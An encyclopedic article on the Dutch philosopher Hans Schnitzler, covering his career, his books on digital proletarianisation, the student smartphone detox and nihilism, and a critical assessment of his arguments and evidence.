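# Hans Schnitzler: Dutch philosopher, essayist and columnist on digital technology

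## Education, career and the turn to digital technology

Hans Schnitzler (The Hague, 1968) is a Dutch philosopher, essayist and columnist who writes for the general public about how digital technology affects its users. He had a column in de Volkskrant, a large national daily, and in 2017 became a columnist for Follow the Money, an investigative journalism platform. He is known mostly for three short books published by De Bezige Bij in Amsterdam. *Het digitale proletariaat* (The Digital Proletariat, 2015) argued that data companies had turned human consciousness into merchandise. *Kleine filosofie van de digitale onthouding* (A Little Philosophy of Digital Abstinence, 2017) grew out of a week his students spent offline, and *Wij nihilisten* (We Nihilists, 2021) is about why people accept technology they complain about.

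The common subject is digitalisation, the move of work, contact, services and government onto networked computers that record what people do. The recording troubles Schnitzler at least as much as the move. When two people talk on a social media platform instead of in a park, every click produces data for a company to analyse. Surveillance capitalism is the business of making money from such data by predicting and steering people's behaviour.

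### From the Vrije Universiteit to de Volkskrant

Schnitzler studied philosophy at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam. His published biographies contain little about his life before he became a writer, and omit the years of his study, the subject of any thesis and any work he did before his newspaper column. Two profiles titled *Hans Schnitzler* give his birth year as 1968, one from Waag, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society, and the other from his publisher, De Bezige Bij, for foreign buyers. That year does not fit VU Magazine's interview with him as an alumnus, which gives his age as 51 when *Wij nihilisten* was new in 2021.

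Schnitzler's column in de Volkskrant is the earliest post in either biography, but neither gives its dates or subjects. It had ended by November 2017, when Job Zomerplaag called him a former columnist in *If you're reading this, you're addicted* (2017), an interview for Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Erasmus Magazine*. It is unclear whether Schnitzler wrote about technology in the newspaper before he wrote a book about it.

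According to De Bezige Bij, he also wrote essays and opinion pieces for NRC Handelsblad and Trouw, the Belgian dailies De Standaard and De Morgen, and Hard Gras, a literary magazine about football.

### Working as a philosopher for the general public

Schnitzler writes books and newspaper columns for general readers rather than journal articles for academic philosophers. He also lectures and teaches. A class tends to lead to a book, the book to a lecture invitation, and the lecture to an interview. Dutch public life has a recognised place for this kind of work, including the honorary title Denker des Vaderlands ("Thinker of the Fatherland"), given to a philosopher who comments on current affairs for a fixed term. In *Wij nihilisten*, Schnitzler recalls that he tried to follow advice on managing one's moods from the late René Gude, who once held the title, but failed and sent an angry tweet.

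He calls that book a pamphlet-like essay and warns readers that it is at times speculative and associative. Waag describes *Het digitale proletariaat* in much the same way. The form suits a writer who wants people to look differently at their phones, and it can help readers recognise their own habits. But establishing how common those habits are, and whether the proposed cause really produces them, requires a different kind of research, which Schnitzler mostly does not do.

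Schnitzler's work resembles diagnosis, and he likes the medical comparison. For his 2017 book he chose an epigraph from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who likens interpreting one's own time to explaining alarming symptoms to a patient while keeping open the possibility of a cure. In 2021 he turned to Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century philosopher who regarded himself as a physician of culture. The comparison is perhaps a little generous to philosophers, because doctors can usually test their diagnoses.

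### De Bildung Academie and the VU

Schnitzler has taught since at least 2015, when he joined De Bildung Academie in Amsterdam. Waag lists his roles there as "builder" and "teacher", so he seems to have helped set up the academy as well as taught there. Bildung is the German educational ideal of forming a whole person rather than training someone for a job. In *Kleine filosofie van de digitale onthouding*, Schnitzler (2017) writes that teachers and students started the academy together because they thought existing education had become too meagre. He describes its aim as self-development, which means learning how you relate to yourself, to other people and to society. On this view, students need more than reading to develop themselves. They also need practices that change how they live, at least for a while.

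His own module, "Digitalisering" (digitalisation), includes a week-long digital detox in which students go without smartphones and social media. He says he never meant them to give these up permanently.

The 2017 book and the question it addresses came directly out of this teaching. Schnitzler dates the idea to an evening in December 2016, when he was cycling home after a class had finished its detox and discussed it. He had already added one book to what he calls a library's worth of reflections on internet culture, but he writes that he had been blind to what lay nearest. The students had just stepped out of digital life and could compare life with and without it, which gave their accounts something the theorists' work lacked. He signed the foreword in August 2017 and dedicated the book to the students.

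Schnitzler also teaches at the VU, though VU Magazine mentions neither a title nor a starting date. The work outside a university post therefore has one foot inside a university. There, too, students surprised him. After the pandemic they could choose between teaching in person and a hybrid form, and he expected them to be desperate for the lecture hall. Most preferred to follow lectures online. His objection was that they might miss meeting the love of their life on the way to campus, a possibility they had not considered. It is a joke with an argument in it, because a chance meeting is exactly the kind of thing that drops out when people judge a technology by its convenience. One class's preference is weak evidence about a generation, of course, and a student with a long commute or a job may have had good reasons that a philosopher on a houseboat does not share. (He received the magazine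 on his, on the river Amstel.)

### Follow the Money

According to Waag, Schnitzler became a regular columnist for Follow the Money on 1 January 2017. The platform started in 2009, according to *Eric Smit*, a Designalism podcast episode with the economist who co-founded it. Follow the Money aims to investigate people, organisations and systems that misbehave, especially financially, or that seriously harm society.

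Schnitzler's criticism of the technology industry suits the platform because it centres on how the industry makes money, although he interprets culture rather than working from documents and accounts as investigative reporters do. He told Erasmus Magazine later that year that a detox can raise awareness, but that the root of the problem is the revenue model, which rewards companies for getting people to click, swipe and like as often as possible.

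Schnitzler continued his column after the period of his first two books. De Bezige Bij's page for his 2021 book, *We Nihilists*, still describes him as a columnist for Follow the Money and a lecturer at the academy. The page gives no end date for either post, so it does not establish whether he holds them today.

### Why digital technology

In *Wij nihilisten* Schnitzler recalls that the analysis in his first book, from 2015, drew a wide response, if only because Edward Snowden had made people more open to a critical view of the information society. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had taken documents from the agency, and newspapers began to publish them in June 2013. They revealed that American and British intelligence services were collecting telephone and internet data on an enormous scale, partly from large technology companies. Schnitzler adds that since about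 2015 the technology elite has been on the defensive and its utopian language has lost much of its credibility.

The first half of this is easy to believe. According to Waag, *Het digitale proletariaat* is in its fifth edition, which is a lot for a philosophical pamphlet. The causal half is harder to check, because Snowden's documents were chiefly about governments, while Schnitzler was criticising companies. The two subjects are connected, since an intelligence service can only demand from a company the data it has stored. Still, a reader could be furious with the National Security Agency and keep using Facebook every day, and Schnitzler himself complains that most people carried on much as before.

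His explanation also covers why people listened in 2015 much more than what first drew him to the subject. He says more about the origins of the later books. He describes the December evening that led to the second book, and also rereading *Nihilisme en cultuur*, a study by the Dutch sociologist Johan Goudsblom, in early 2017, as Donald Trump entered the White House. He writes that Trump's indifference to truth and morality made him see how strongly digital life sharpens nihilism, the condition in which the highest values have lost their authority. This eventually led to his 2021 essay. So within a couple of months around New Year 2017, Schnitzler had the idea for one book, began a new column and started the reading behind another book. If digital technology became the settled centre of his career at a particular point, this period is a better candidate than 2013.

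He explains why he has stayed with the subject in the foreword to *Wij nihilisten*, where he says he is increasingly convinced that societies can deal successfully with climate change, inequality and recovery from the pandemic only once they have repaired the internet, because people see the world through it. He does not defend this very strong claim there. A weaker version seems right to me only in some cases. Public argument about climate policy suffers when the channels that carry it reward outrage, but a government can insulate houses or raise a tax without first fixing social media.

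In keeping with this conviction, Schnitzler has no smartphone. He told VU Magazine that this is not always easy and that he would find it hard to use one without watching cat films all day. He still keeps ending up on Twitter on his computer. He presents living without a smartphone as a form of resistance but does not ask everyone to do the same. When the magazine asked about the worst that could happen, he pointed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. He saw it as a case of officials reducing people to their data in systems that hardly anyone could see into. His concern with digitalisation thus extends to government systems, which citizens cannot simply opt out of.

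### Lectures and broadcasts

De Bezige Bij calls him a frequent guest on radio and television. The earliest appearance that Schnitzler himself describes is an interview with the poet and journalist Wim Brands in early 2015, when *Het digitale proletariaat* was published. Brands sighed that we stand there and watch it happen. Schnitzler returned to the remark six years later in *Wij nihilisten*, where he judged that people were still standing and watching, though a little more alertly.

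On 21 November 2017 he was due to lecture on the detox at the Erasmus Pavilion, on the Rotterdam campus. In an Erasmus Magazine interview published five days earlier, he called for measures beyond self-control. He argued that governments should treat the attention industry as critically as tobacco and gambling, and that products should carry a label stating how far they share a user's data with third parties. He hoped the label would push companies towards designs that collect less data. That hope is optimistic, because a label can help someone choose between two apps but does little for a person whose friends all use the same one. Schnitzler himself said that politicians would have to take on the revenue model.

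Zomerplaag also asked whether he feared being dismissed as a Luddite, someone who opposes all machines. Schnitzler answered that the charge was becoming stale. He said that technology does represent progress and hope, and that criticizing one development does not mean opposing progress in general.

In 2019 the angry tweet led to a debate on the radio programme *Met het Oog op Morgen*. The Tegenlicht documentary maker Roland Duong, an admirer who called *Wij nihilisten* indispensable, later spoke to Schnitzler for a podcast. Duong (2021) presented the podcast in *Hoe vinden we onze levenslust terug in een digitale wereld?*, published on the website of the broadcaster VPRO on 12 November.

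### Books

The biography from Schnitzler's publisher, De Bezige Bij, dates his second book to 2016, but the book's colophon gives 2017 and its foreword dates from August 2017. The years of the last three titles come from *Hans Schnitzler*, a list by the bookseller De Slegte that doesn't name the publishers.

- 2015: *Het digitale proletariaat* (The Digital Proletariat), De Bezige Bij
- 2017: *Kleine filosofie van de digitale onthouding* (A Little Philosophy of Digital Abstinence), De Bezige Bij
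- 2021: *Wij nihilisten* (We Nihilists), De Bezige Bij
- 2023: *Digitale detox* (Digital Detox), publisher not listed
- 2024: *Filosofie van de kroeg* (Philosophy of the Pub), publisher not listed
- 2024: *De mens, de machine & de therapeut* (The Human, the Machine and the Therapist), publisher not listed

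## The Digital Proletariat and the student detox, 2015 to 2017

Karl Marx used the word proletarian for a person who owns neither land nor machines and so has to sell working time to someone who does. In *Het digitale proletariaat* Schnitzler applies it to people who live online. According to the summary on BookBeat, a subscription service for e-books and audiobooks, people who process information have replaced factory workers, owners of big data have replaced industrialists, and giant servers have replaced machines. The new industry organises the mind instead of labour, exhausts its workers mentally rather than physically, and pollutes minds rather than the environment.

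Schnitzler's digital proletarian is a person whose whole consciousness has become merchandise, including attention, emotions, friendships, ideas and fantasies. A factory owner bought hours of a worker's day and had no commercial use for the worker's friendships or daydreams, but data companies have a use for both.

He argues that such a person is in danger of losing *levenskennis*, the knowledge of how to live, and *handelingsbekwaamheid*, the ability to act. In Dutch law the second term means the capacity to make binding decisions for oneself, which minors mostly lack, so Schnitzler's use of it for adults is pointed. He calls the end state total proletarianisation.

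Anyone can check the account of what the companies sell against how they earn their money. The claim that people lose abilities is much harder to check because it needs evidence about people, which even a close comparison with factories cannot provide.

### One evening of scrolling

Young Dutch people now spend much of the day in the position Schnitzler describes. Hochgemuth's *These students go back to analogue*, an article in the Amsterdam university magazine Folia, cites research by the Trimbos Institute, which studies mental health and addiction. According to that research, Generation Z spends about 9.2 hours a day on screens, including 4 hours and 27 minutes on a smartphone.

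On Schnitzler's comparison, a student using her phone in the evening is at work. She might sit down at eight, meaning to look for ten minutes and then call her sister, and by half past eleven be tired and not have called. In that time she watches a video about baking bread, lingers over a photo of an ex-boyfriend and writes condolences under a friend's message. Her pauses and taps are the raw material. The servers compare them with those of millions of other users to select what is most likely to keep her watching, and the company sells advertisers the space in between. Her friendship is part of the product too, because she comes back twice to see whether her friend has replied.

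The missed call would be a small loss of the ability to act, because a system built to hold her attention got in the way of her plan. The knowledge of how to live would fade more slowly. Typing condolences takes ten seconds, but a person doesn't learn from it how to sit next to someone who is crying, and after enough evenings like this one might never learn.

The comparison fits parts of the student's evening badly. A polluted river harms people downstream who never set foot in the factory, whereas her evening mostly harms herself, apart from whatever her clicks help to spread. She also liked the bread video. People failed to call their sisters in the age of television too, so one evening cannot show whether she has lost an ability or simply lacked willpower.

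### Unpaid, and free to leave

Marx would have had a more basic objection. He calls workers exploited because their wage is worth less than what their work produces, and the owner keeps the difference. They accept these terms because the alternative is hunger, whereas the student on the sofa receives no wage and can delete the app.

The missing wage is perhaps the smaller problem with Schnitzler's comparison, since one could say that the company pays users in kind, with videos and messaging, and keeps whatever their data earn beyond the cost of these services. But someone would then have to show that users' scrolling creates the value, rather than the engineers' work or the advertisers' budgets. Marxists themselves have trouble with this. In *A Digital Age Without Proletarians*, Broca (2017) reviewed a book by Mariano Zukerfeld, who wants to rebuild the critique of capitalism around knowledge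 instead of labour. Broca objected that Zukerfeld lacks a convincing theory of value. Schnitzler's comparison lacks one too, if he means it as economics.

The objection that users can leave is harder to answer. Leaving causes real difficulty when a study group or a football team arranges everything in one app, but nothing like hunger. Schnitzler's later statements lend the objection considerable support. In *Wij nihilisten*, where he turns his attention from the companies to their users, he writes that people submit voluntarily to the compulsion of algorithms. He told Montessori Magazine (2022) that children have a right to an internet connection, because life without one no longer works, but no right to a phone. So on his own view a person can give up the phone, which does most of the recording, but not the internet.

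A different reply is that deleting an app does not free anyone from this kind of power. *Foucault in een digitale context*, a blog post from the Dutch publisher Boom, compares Schnitzler with the philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek. Both draw on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how institutions and their routines shape the people inside them. Verbeek thinks that people cannot escape the power of their material surroundings but can relate to it critically and form themselves in doing so. Schnitzler is less optimistic about how much independence people have. If he is right, the freedom to leave a platform means less than it seems to, because the habits the platform has formed also shape the decision to stay. But almost any behaviour would then fit the theory, because one could attribute staying to the platform's power and leaving to luck in resisting it.

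### Proletarianisation as a loss of knowledge

The argument makes better sense if the proletarian is defined by lost knowledge rather than low pay. This definition comes from the French philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler. When a mechanical loom takes over a weaver's skill, the weaver becomes a proletarian in Stiegler's sense, whatever the new wage is. In *Proletarianization, deproletarianization, and the rise of the amateur*, Dillet distinguishes three forms in Stiegler's work: producers lose the knowledge of how to make things, consumers lose the knowledge of how to live, and generalised proletarianisation extends the loss to everyone, including people who work with their heads. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler argues that the World Wide Web brought a new stage of the process from 1993, which he called an era of systemic stupidity.

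Schnitzler's conclusion is so close to this that he very likely drew on Stiegler. His concepts of ability to act and knowledge of life look like Dutch versions of Stiegler's *savoir-faire* and *savoir-vivre*, and his total proletarianisation looks like Stiegler's generalised proletarianisation. In the interview with Montessori Magazine he also called technology both a poison and a medicine. Stiegler usually describes it the same way, using the Greek word *pharmakon*, which means both. These similarities don't prove that Schnitzler borrowed from Stiegler, and the idea of the *pharmakon* was already in Plato.

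On this reading, the lack of a wage no longer matters, and the ability to leave matters less, because a weaver who walks out of the mill does not regain the old craft. But the reading also opens Schnitzler to the objections made to Stiegler. Manche (2021), in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, traces Stiegler's project to a footnote in *Capital* in which Marx regretted that nobody had written a critical history of technology. Her title raises the question of whether someone who starts from that footnote is still criticising capitalism or is now criticising machines. This objection applies less to Schnitzler, who blames the companies' revenue models and told the Montessori interviewer that the phone itself is not the problem.

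Schnitzler is more vulnerable to Hutnyk's criticism of Stiegler in *Proletarianisation*, which argues that Stiegler leaves out class consciousness and struggle. Marx thought factories created their own opposition by bringing together hundreds of workers with the same grievance. A student scrolling on the sofa has no colleagues to strike with. The summary of Schnitzler's book ends with a call for reflection, which is less than Marx hoped for from the proletariat.

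### How reviewers received it

The newspaper NRC Handelsblad gave the book four stars. An excerpt on *A Little Philosophy of Digital Abstinence*, the publisher De Bezige Bij's page for foreign buyers, calls Schnitzler "a born philosopher" and his analysis "Marxist-tinted". It praises the clarity with which he cites thinkers such as Marcuse, Kant, Marx and Sloterdijk, but does not mention Stiegler. "Tinted" seems right, because Schnitzler takes the figure of the proletarian from Marx but leaves out most of the economics.

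On the same page, the philosopher Ad Verbrugge calls the book alarming and its author erudite and enthralling. Waag's *Book presentation Het digitale proletariaat* lists Verbrugge and Waag's founder, Marleen Stikker, as speaking with Schnitzler at a public presentation of the book. Because publishers choose which praise to print, these two verdicts show that serious readers took the book seriously, but not what its critics thought. The most searching criticism of its central idea is one that Marxists had already made of Stiegler.

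### A week without a smartphone

Schnitzler told Montessori Magazine that after the book came out he felt drawn to teaching again, having spent a long time writing alone. The interviewer, Sam de Vlieger, describes him as a former teacher in secondary and higher education, a detail missing from his published biographies. De Bildung Academie asked him to join, and the week offline became part of his module there.

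The week offline fits the theory of Schnitzler's first book, perhaps better than he planned. If life online takes away people's ability to act, going offline should restore some of it. In the introduction to *Kleine filosofie van de digitale onthouding*, he asks whether a digital environment answers to human values such as self-determination and *handelingsbekwaamheid* (the ability to act), a term he had also used in 2015. He justifies the experiment by arguing that people understand things by contrast. They recognise good because there is bad, and the digital because there is the analogue. That contrast has almost disappeared now that phones are always within reach, and a week without them restores it.

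By August 2017 five cohorts, just over 100 students, had gone through the detox, and Schnitzler had interviewed 15 of them in depth. He arranged their stories into three chapters by theme. The chapter on reality runs to about 40 pages and the one on alienation to about 44. Although the companies are after attention, the chapter on the attack on attention has only 14 pages.

Reality comes first because of the word *echt* (real). Schnitzler writes that it would have been by far the most prominent word in a word cloud of the interviews, mostly in the comparative. Students said bedrooms and public spaces felt more real, and conversations more real and deeper. One spoke of a pure state of being. Schnitzler didn't make the word cloud, so this is his strong impression as a teacher, not a count.

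The best of the stories is about Anne, a first-year student of public administration who was used to recording her life on Instagram and Snapchat. During the detox she went to a concert and worried about how she would share it. The worry lasted into the music, then gave way to relief. Now, she told Schnitzler, she was simply really there. Even without her phone, she had kept thinking about an audience for a while, which a survey question about screen time would not have revealed. Her story makes the claim that a person's experiences have become merchandise somewhat more concrete, because she had been sorting hers for display while she was still having them.

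Alienation is also Marx's term, for the condition of a worker to whom the product of his work, and eventually other people and himself, seem foreign. In the book's description, the publisher presents the idea through everyday questions, such as whether Facebook friends exist and whether people have a different identity online. One student quoted in the notice for a later lecture, the University of Twente's *Digital detox*, realised only during the week how numb he was the rest of the time.

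Schnitzler told Erasmus Magazine that students slept better and found it easier to concentrate. One student who was always late started to arrive on time, and another felt smarter and more responsible for how she spent her day. Of the students' reports, these come closest to describing a recovered ability to act. They are also the results an employer would want from a week offline, which is odd given Schnitzler's criticism of efficiency.

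### What the interviews can show

The interviews show, in enough detail for a reader to recognise it, that some students experienced the week this way. Such accounts are useful because they can include answers, such as "more real", that few questionnaires offer. Researchers often start with a handful of long conversations because they do not yet know what to measure.

The students' accounts cannot show that the missing phone caused the change. Schnitzler had no comparison group, and a lot besides the phone was different that week. The students were doing something unusual together and knew they would have to talk about it afterwards, which would probably make anyone pay closer attention to their surroundings. A second class that kept its phones and wrote a diary would have helped to separate the effect of giving up the phone from the effect of having to report on the week.

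Schnitzler's own principle of contrast also suggests a less flattering explanation. He compares the returning students to astronauts delighted to feel gravity again, but astronauts soon get used to gravity. If the park was beautiful because it differed from the week before, it might look ordinary by the third month.

Schnitzler may also have influenced what the students told him. He was their teacher, had set the exercise, and had published a fierce book about the digital world two years earlier, so they could guess what he hoped to hear. Even honest people tend to tell the part of a story that interests the listener. He interviewed about one student in seven, and the introduction does not explain how he chose them. Students who choose a place like De Bildung Academie are also not a typical group. Schnitzler nevertheless writes that readers may replace "millennial" with "baby boomer" throughout,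 because the students' stories are everyone's stories. Fifteen interviews cannot support that claim. In *Voorwoord bij de zesde druk*, written for the revised edition, Schnitzler (2023) put the total number of detox students at about 200, but the number of interviews was still 15.

The results also raise a problem for the first book. A student who becomes punctual within days had probably stopped using the ability to be on time rather than lost it. A weaver who has lost the craft does not regain it after a week away from the loom. If Schnitzler's students are typical, "proletarianisation" is too strong a word for what had happened to them, though it might still fit people who never acquired the ability.

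### A randomised trial

Noah Castelo, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment, unlike the detox, in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*. They assigned 467 people to two groups. An app blocked the internet on one group's phones for two weeks, while the other group carried on as usual and had its own block in the following two weeks. Everyone could still make calls, send text messages and use the internet on a computer.

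Mental health and well-being improved by about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average person past roughly 69 per cent of the group. The researchers measured sustained attention with a computer task rather than by asking people, and it improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With the block on, participants spent more time with other people, exercising and outdoors, which explained part of the benefit.

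The trial is decent support for what Schnitzler's students told him about mood and concentration, and it is consistent with the walks in the park. It is weaker support for his 2022 claim in Montessori Magazine that pupils who try a detox will notice their attention and concentration increase by leaps, because a quarter of a standard deviation is a modest improvement. Participants also knew whether the block was on, which can colour answers about mood, and many did not keep it on for the full two weeks. The researchers report that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but 88 per cent would do so by chance if each outcome had an even, independent chance of improving.

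Such gains may not last. In *Hoe ontsnap je aan je scherm?*, an NPO Radio 1 podcast episode about events where visitors hand in their phones, the communication scientist Lieven de Marez says that going offline together works for a few moments but does not break a pattern. He recommends training instead, in blocks of two to three hours without touching the phone. This is an expert's judgement, not a trial result, but Schnitzler's book contains a small piece of evidence for it. Schnitzler sent the first draft to Stijn Out, one of its main characters. After finishing it, Out replied that he had just removed Instagram, Snapchat and his e-mail app from his phone, which means they had still been there when he started reading.

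Schnitzler opens the introduction by saying that this is not a self-help book, but he ends it with this story and adds that perhaps he has written one after all. The denial fairly describes his intentions. He told the Montessori interviewer that he chose the word "abstinence" for the title because it belongs to a tradition of self-discipline, whereas "detox" suggests that technology is only a poison. Readers still wanted instructions, and the 2023 edition, now called *Digitale detox*, has practical tips.

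## We Nihilists, 2021: why people accept the technology they complain about

Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in 2007. Schnitzler begins *Wij nihilisten* by asking how, in the barely fifteen years that followed, a small technical elite managed to build an environment that feels to most people like a second skin. He looks at what users wanted, whereas his first book explained the industry's success by what companies take from them.

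Schnitzler's provisional answer is that the elite who build the technology offered people a world they already desired. He thinks this elite has basically the same dreams as the average person with a screen. If that is true, studying the people who build the technology also means studying everyone who uses it, and the problem is not primarily technical. He calls it a human problem, or a cultural task, and compares it with the climate crisis, where people also have to ask what they themselves contribute.

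Schnitzler draws on *Het internet is stuk* (2019), in which Marleen Stikker argues that the internet is broken but that we can repair it. Stikker, the founder of Waag, had started De Digitale Stad, the first Dutch virtual community, in 1993. Schnitzler looks more closely at her "we". The people who are supposed to repair the internet also keep it running every time they browse, so a repair plan has to consider their motives.

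### A reasonable price

The opening case is a 2019 interview in de Volkskrant with Piet Hein Coebergh, who held a senior teaching and research post in PR and social media at the Hogeschool Leiden, a university of applied sciences. He said that life under constant observation was not so bad, because people are not bothered by it. In his view, technology made the world safer and more beautiful, and it was quite reasonable to give up privacy in return. On balance, he said, technology brings us more happiness than sadness.

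Schnitzler answered with a tweet that summarised these views and called Coebergh an idiot, with a full stop after each word. The tweet got 35 retweets, 64 likes and about twenty approving comments, and led to a radio debate with Coebergh. Coebergh said during the debate that he tracked his daughters with his smartphone and was extremely satisfied with the arrangement. Schnitzler writes that he had trouble keeping his temper. This is Schnitzler's own account, and Coebergh might tell it differently.

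He admits that the response to his tweet gave him some satisfaction. This supports his argument more than he acknowledges, because he had already written two books against the attention industry when he posted something angry and enjoyed the likes.

Schnitzler objects partly that Coebergh leaves some harms out when he weighs them against the benefits. Data profiling mostly harms minorities and people in poor neighbourhoods, and a comfortable user who asks himself whether he is bothered will not notice them. He will also not notice what conspiracy theories and online hate campaigns do to a democracy. Someone who likes weighing benefits against harms can accept all of this and redo the calculation with these harms included.

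But Schnitzler also objects to the weighing itself. He hears in Coebergh's words the utilitarian principle of the greatest happiness for the greatest number, with happiness reduced to convenience, speed, efficiency and the absence of friction. Utilitarians would have good reason to protest, because what he describes is closer to measuring customer satisfaction. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill counted the suffering of everyone affected, and Mill thought some pleasures better than others.

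His objection is stronger in the case of the daughters. A father looks at a map, sees that his daughter is at the hockey club and feels relieved. If she doesn't mind, neither of them can name a harm, yet she may grow up without ever having been somewhere her father could not find her. Whether that matters depends on what one thinks growing up is for, and comparing pleasant and unpleasant feelings won't settle that. The law professors Simone van der Hof and Ton Liefaard and the digital literacy specialist Remco Pijpers raised a similar worry in an opinion piece in de Volkskrant, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2022). They wrote that monitoring through data has come to count as a sign of loving attention, and asked what this does to children's privacy and autonomy. By their account, Coebergh's habit is an ordinary one.

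### From the death of God to the app

To explain why people accept such a bargain, Schnitzler goes back to Nietzsche, who predicted in his notebooks that the rise of nihilism would define the next two centuries. Europeans had long looked to Christianity for the purpose of life. Nietzsche called the loss of Christianity's authority "the death of God". The moral rules survived but, as Schnitzler puts it, without a sender. People could still believe they ought to be honest without being able to say who or what required it.

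Nobody can live comfortably with that. People could escape it by creating new values, but Nietzsche thought Christianity had bred this ability out of them and made them docile. So they become passive nihilists, who believe in little and look for a new idol to fill the gap. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche called this type the last man, a person who wants comfort, safety and small pleasures, looks after his health and announces with a wink that he has discovered happiness. Schnitzler had already used "the last man?" as the title of the closing chapter of his 2017 book.

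Schnitzler considers technology the most popular new idol. He uses the old Greek word *technè*, practical know-how, and says it comes with a promise that we can become gods ourselves. People now expect guidance from data, as they once did from priests. The result is techno-solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technical solution. His examples are the officials who hurriedly organised an "appathon" to fight the pandemic, and ecomodernists, who want to overcome the climate crisis with more technology, such as nuclear power and more intensive farming.

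Schnitzler interprets these examples a bit hastily. An official who calls for an app in the middle of a pandemic may just be desperate, and someone can favour a nuclear power station because it emits little carbon dioxide without expecting machines to solve loneliness.

A larger gap in the argument is that losing a given purpose doesn't explain why people turn to technology in particular. People have also turned to nationalism, psychotherapy and football. Schnitzler has a partial explanation, since a phone can satisfy any passing want within seconds, including the want not to think about purpose. He told VU Magazine that people quell the feeling of emptiness by scrolling aimlessly. That seems right about how people spend some evenings, but it doesn't explain practical uses of a phone, such as finding the dentist.

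A year later, he gave a plainer version when Montessori Magazine asked him why people are so careless with their data. He said that people have freed themselves from the church and parental authority and now have to think for themselves, which is hard, so they are tempted to leave the choices to technology. This version does not rely on the last man or the death of God. It is also easier to test, because a researcher could check whether people who find decisions burdensome hand more of them over to apps.

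### The inner nerd

Schnitzler calls the elite the virtual class, a highly educated group of computer scientists, system builders and game developers who in his view have become the dominant force in culture. Its typical member is the nerd. In the VU Magazine interview he said that nerds want control, predictability, convenience and no friction, and that they want to hand over human abilities to something outside themselves. He added that everyone has these wishes, but they are stronger in nerds. He said that technology strengthens capacities people already have, and that a smartphone gives them more opportunities to communicate and be seen.

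It is easy to recognise oneself in the visitor to a strange city who reads forty reviews before choosing a restaurant, looks at the menu in advance and follows the blue dot on the map to the door. The meal will probably be fine, but the visitor has avoided asking anyone for directions and will not come home with a story about a terrible restaurant.

The book has three parts about the nerd. *Welkom in Nerdistan* (Welcome to Nerdistan) describes the elite's world and its sometimes strange ambitions, and *Het nihilisme van de nerd* (The Nihilism of the Nerd) interprets those ambitions as answers to a lack of purpose. The third part, on three striking forms of this nihilism, is called *Opstandigheid tegen het menselijke bestaan* (Rebellion against Human Existence). Hannah Arendt used nearly the same words in *The Human Condition* for the wish to exchange life as given for something people have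 made themselves. A closing chapter about the fight with our inner nerd offers the cure.

The claim that the nerd's wishes are also ours fits the services much better than the business behind them. People signed up because they wanted to send photographs to their friends for free. Hardly any of them wanted a company to record how long they looked at each photograph, but the recording came with the service, on terms that few of them read. Schnitzler is right that most users put up with the recording once they know about it, but his provisional answer depends on desire, which is much stronger than tolerance.

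### Chosen values, and a man without a smartphone

Schnitzler presents his remedy as a medical cure, following Nietzsche's advice that people should be their own doctors. The first step is awareness, because he thinks people cannot change a habit while they see no alternative to it. He insists that he is not preaching doom and calls the book a wry mirror and a cheerful encouragement.

Schnitzler was more practical with VU Magazine. He said people should step back, put up with the discomfort of examining themselves, and ask what they find important and how they could live so as to become wiser. The answers form what he calls a register of values, which they can use to judge and guide their use of technology. He also believes in radical experiments, such as the detox he gives his students. As another, he suggests sending people who work on the Zuidas, Amsterdam's financial district, to help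 with debt relief for a while.

The debt relief idea is better than it looks because it doesn't rely on introspection. A last man who writes a register of values may well put health, safety and convenience at the top and carry on as before, but a banker who spends a month face to face with people who cannot pay their rent might list different values.

Schnitzler told Montessori Magazine that values change with place and stage of life. This makes it harder to see why anyone should hold to a chosen value against a well-designed app. Johan Goudsblom, whose study of nihilism Schnitzler had reread in 2017, had a partial answer. Goudsblom escaped the problem when he noticed that the demand for truth was inviolable for him, though he had not chosen it from a list. People may learn more about their values from what they refuse to give up than from what they write down, so an experiment such as a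 week offline may be more useful than the register.

Schnitzler has no smartphone and doubts that he could use one sensibly. He told VU Magazine that he also never walks around in public listening to music, because he wants to experience everything around him. Although he recommends self-examination, he has dealt with his own weakness mostly by not owning the device. This is sensible, and it suggests that insight alone is not enough, even for him.

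### The benefits affair

Schnitzler's example of the worst that could happen is the childcare benefits affair, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and ruined many of them by ordering them to repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. After discussing it in the VU Magazine interview, Schnitzler said he fears that people will turn into robots who obediently walk their 10,000 steps and check an app to find out how they slept. He thinks everyone will start to look alike because everyone adjusts to the same kind of data.

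The person with the step counter bought it and can leave it in a drawer, but the parents had not been tempted by convenience, and self-knowledge would not have helped them against a demand for tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, because a harsh law and the courts that upheld it caused much of the harm.

If the affair supports any claim about mentality, it is a claim about the officials. Schnitzler made roughly this point to Montessori Magazine. He named efficiency, speed and self-reliance among the values of the big technology companies, and gave the affair as an example of where such values can lead. That is plausible, though tax offices were pursuing efficiency long before Silicon Valley.

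### Who is let off

An obvious objection is that if the cause lies in our culture and ourselves, companies can say they only give people what they want, and lawmakers can wait for everyone to become wiser. Food and tobacco companies have long talked about personal responsibility for much the same reason.

In *Wij nihilisten*, Schnitzler writes that popular criticism of the internet rightly targets the companies that hoard data and violate privacy, that criticism of the system remains necessary, and that designers should make ethics central to their work. But he argues that none of this explains why TikTok is so successful or Google's digital assistant so popular, because their success also depends on a public with a certain frame of mind. He has criticized the companies elsewhere too, saying in the 2022 interview that pupils should have a right not to be tracked and targeted.

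The reply shows that he does not want to excuse anyone, but it does not settle how much each explanation accounts for. Some of his own evidence supports the explanation based on the companies' power. He describes how they used the pandemic to strengthen their grip on government and education. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and still a large shareholder in its parent company, led a commission to prepare the state of New York for the time after the virus. Amazon won a contract to store the data of Australia's coronavirus app, and Microsoft and Facebook offered schools their teaching technology for free. A twelve-year-old who had to use the software her school had picked was not using it because she wanted a frictionless life.

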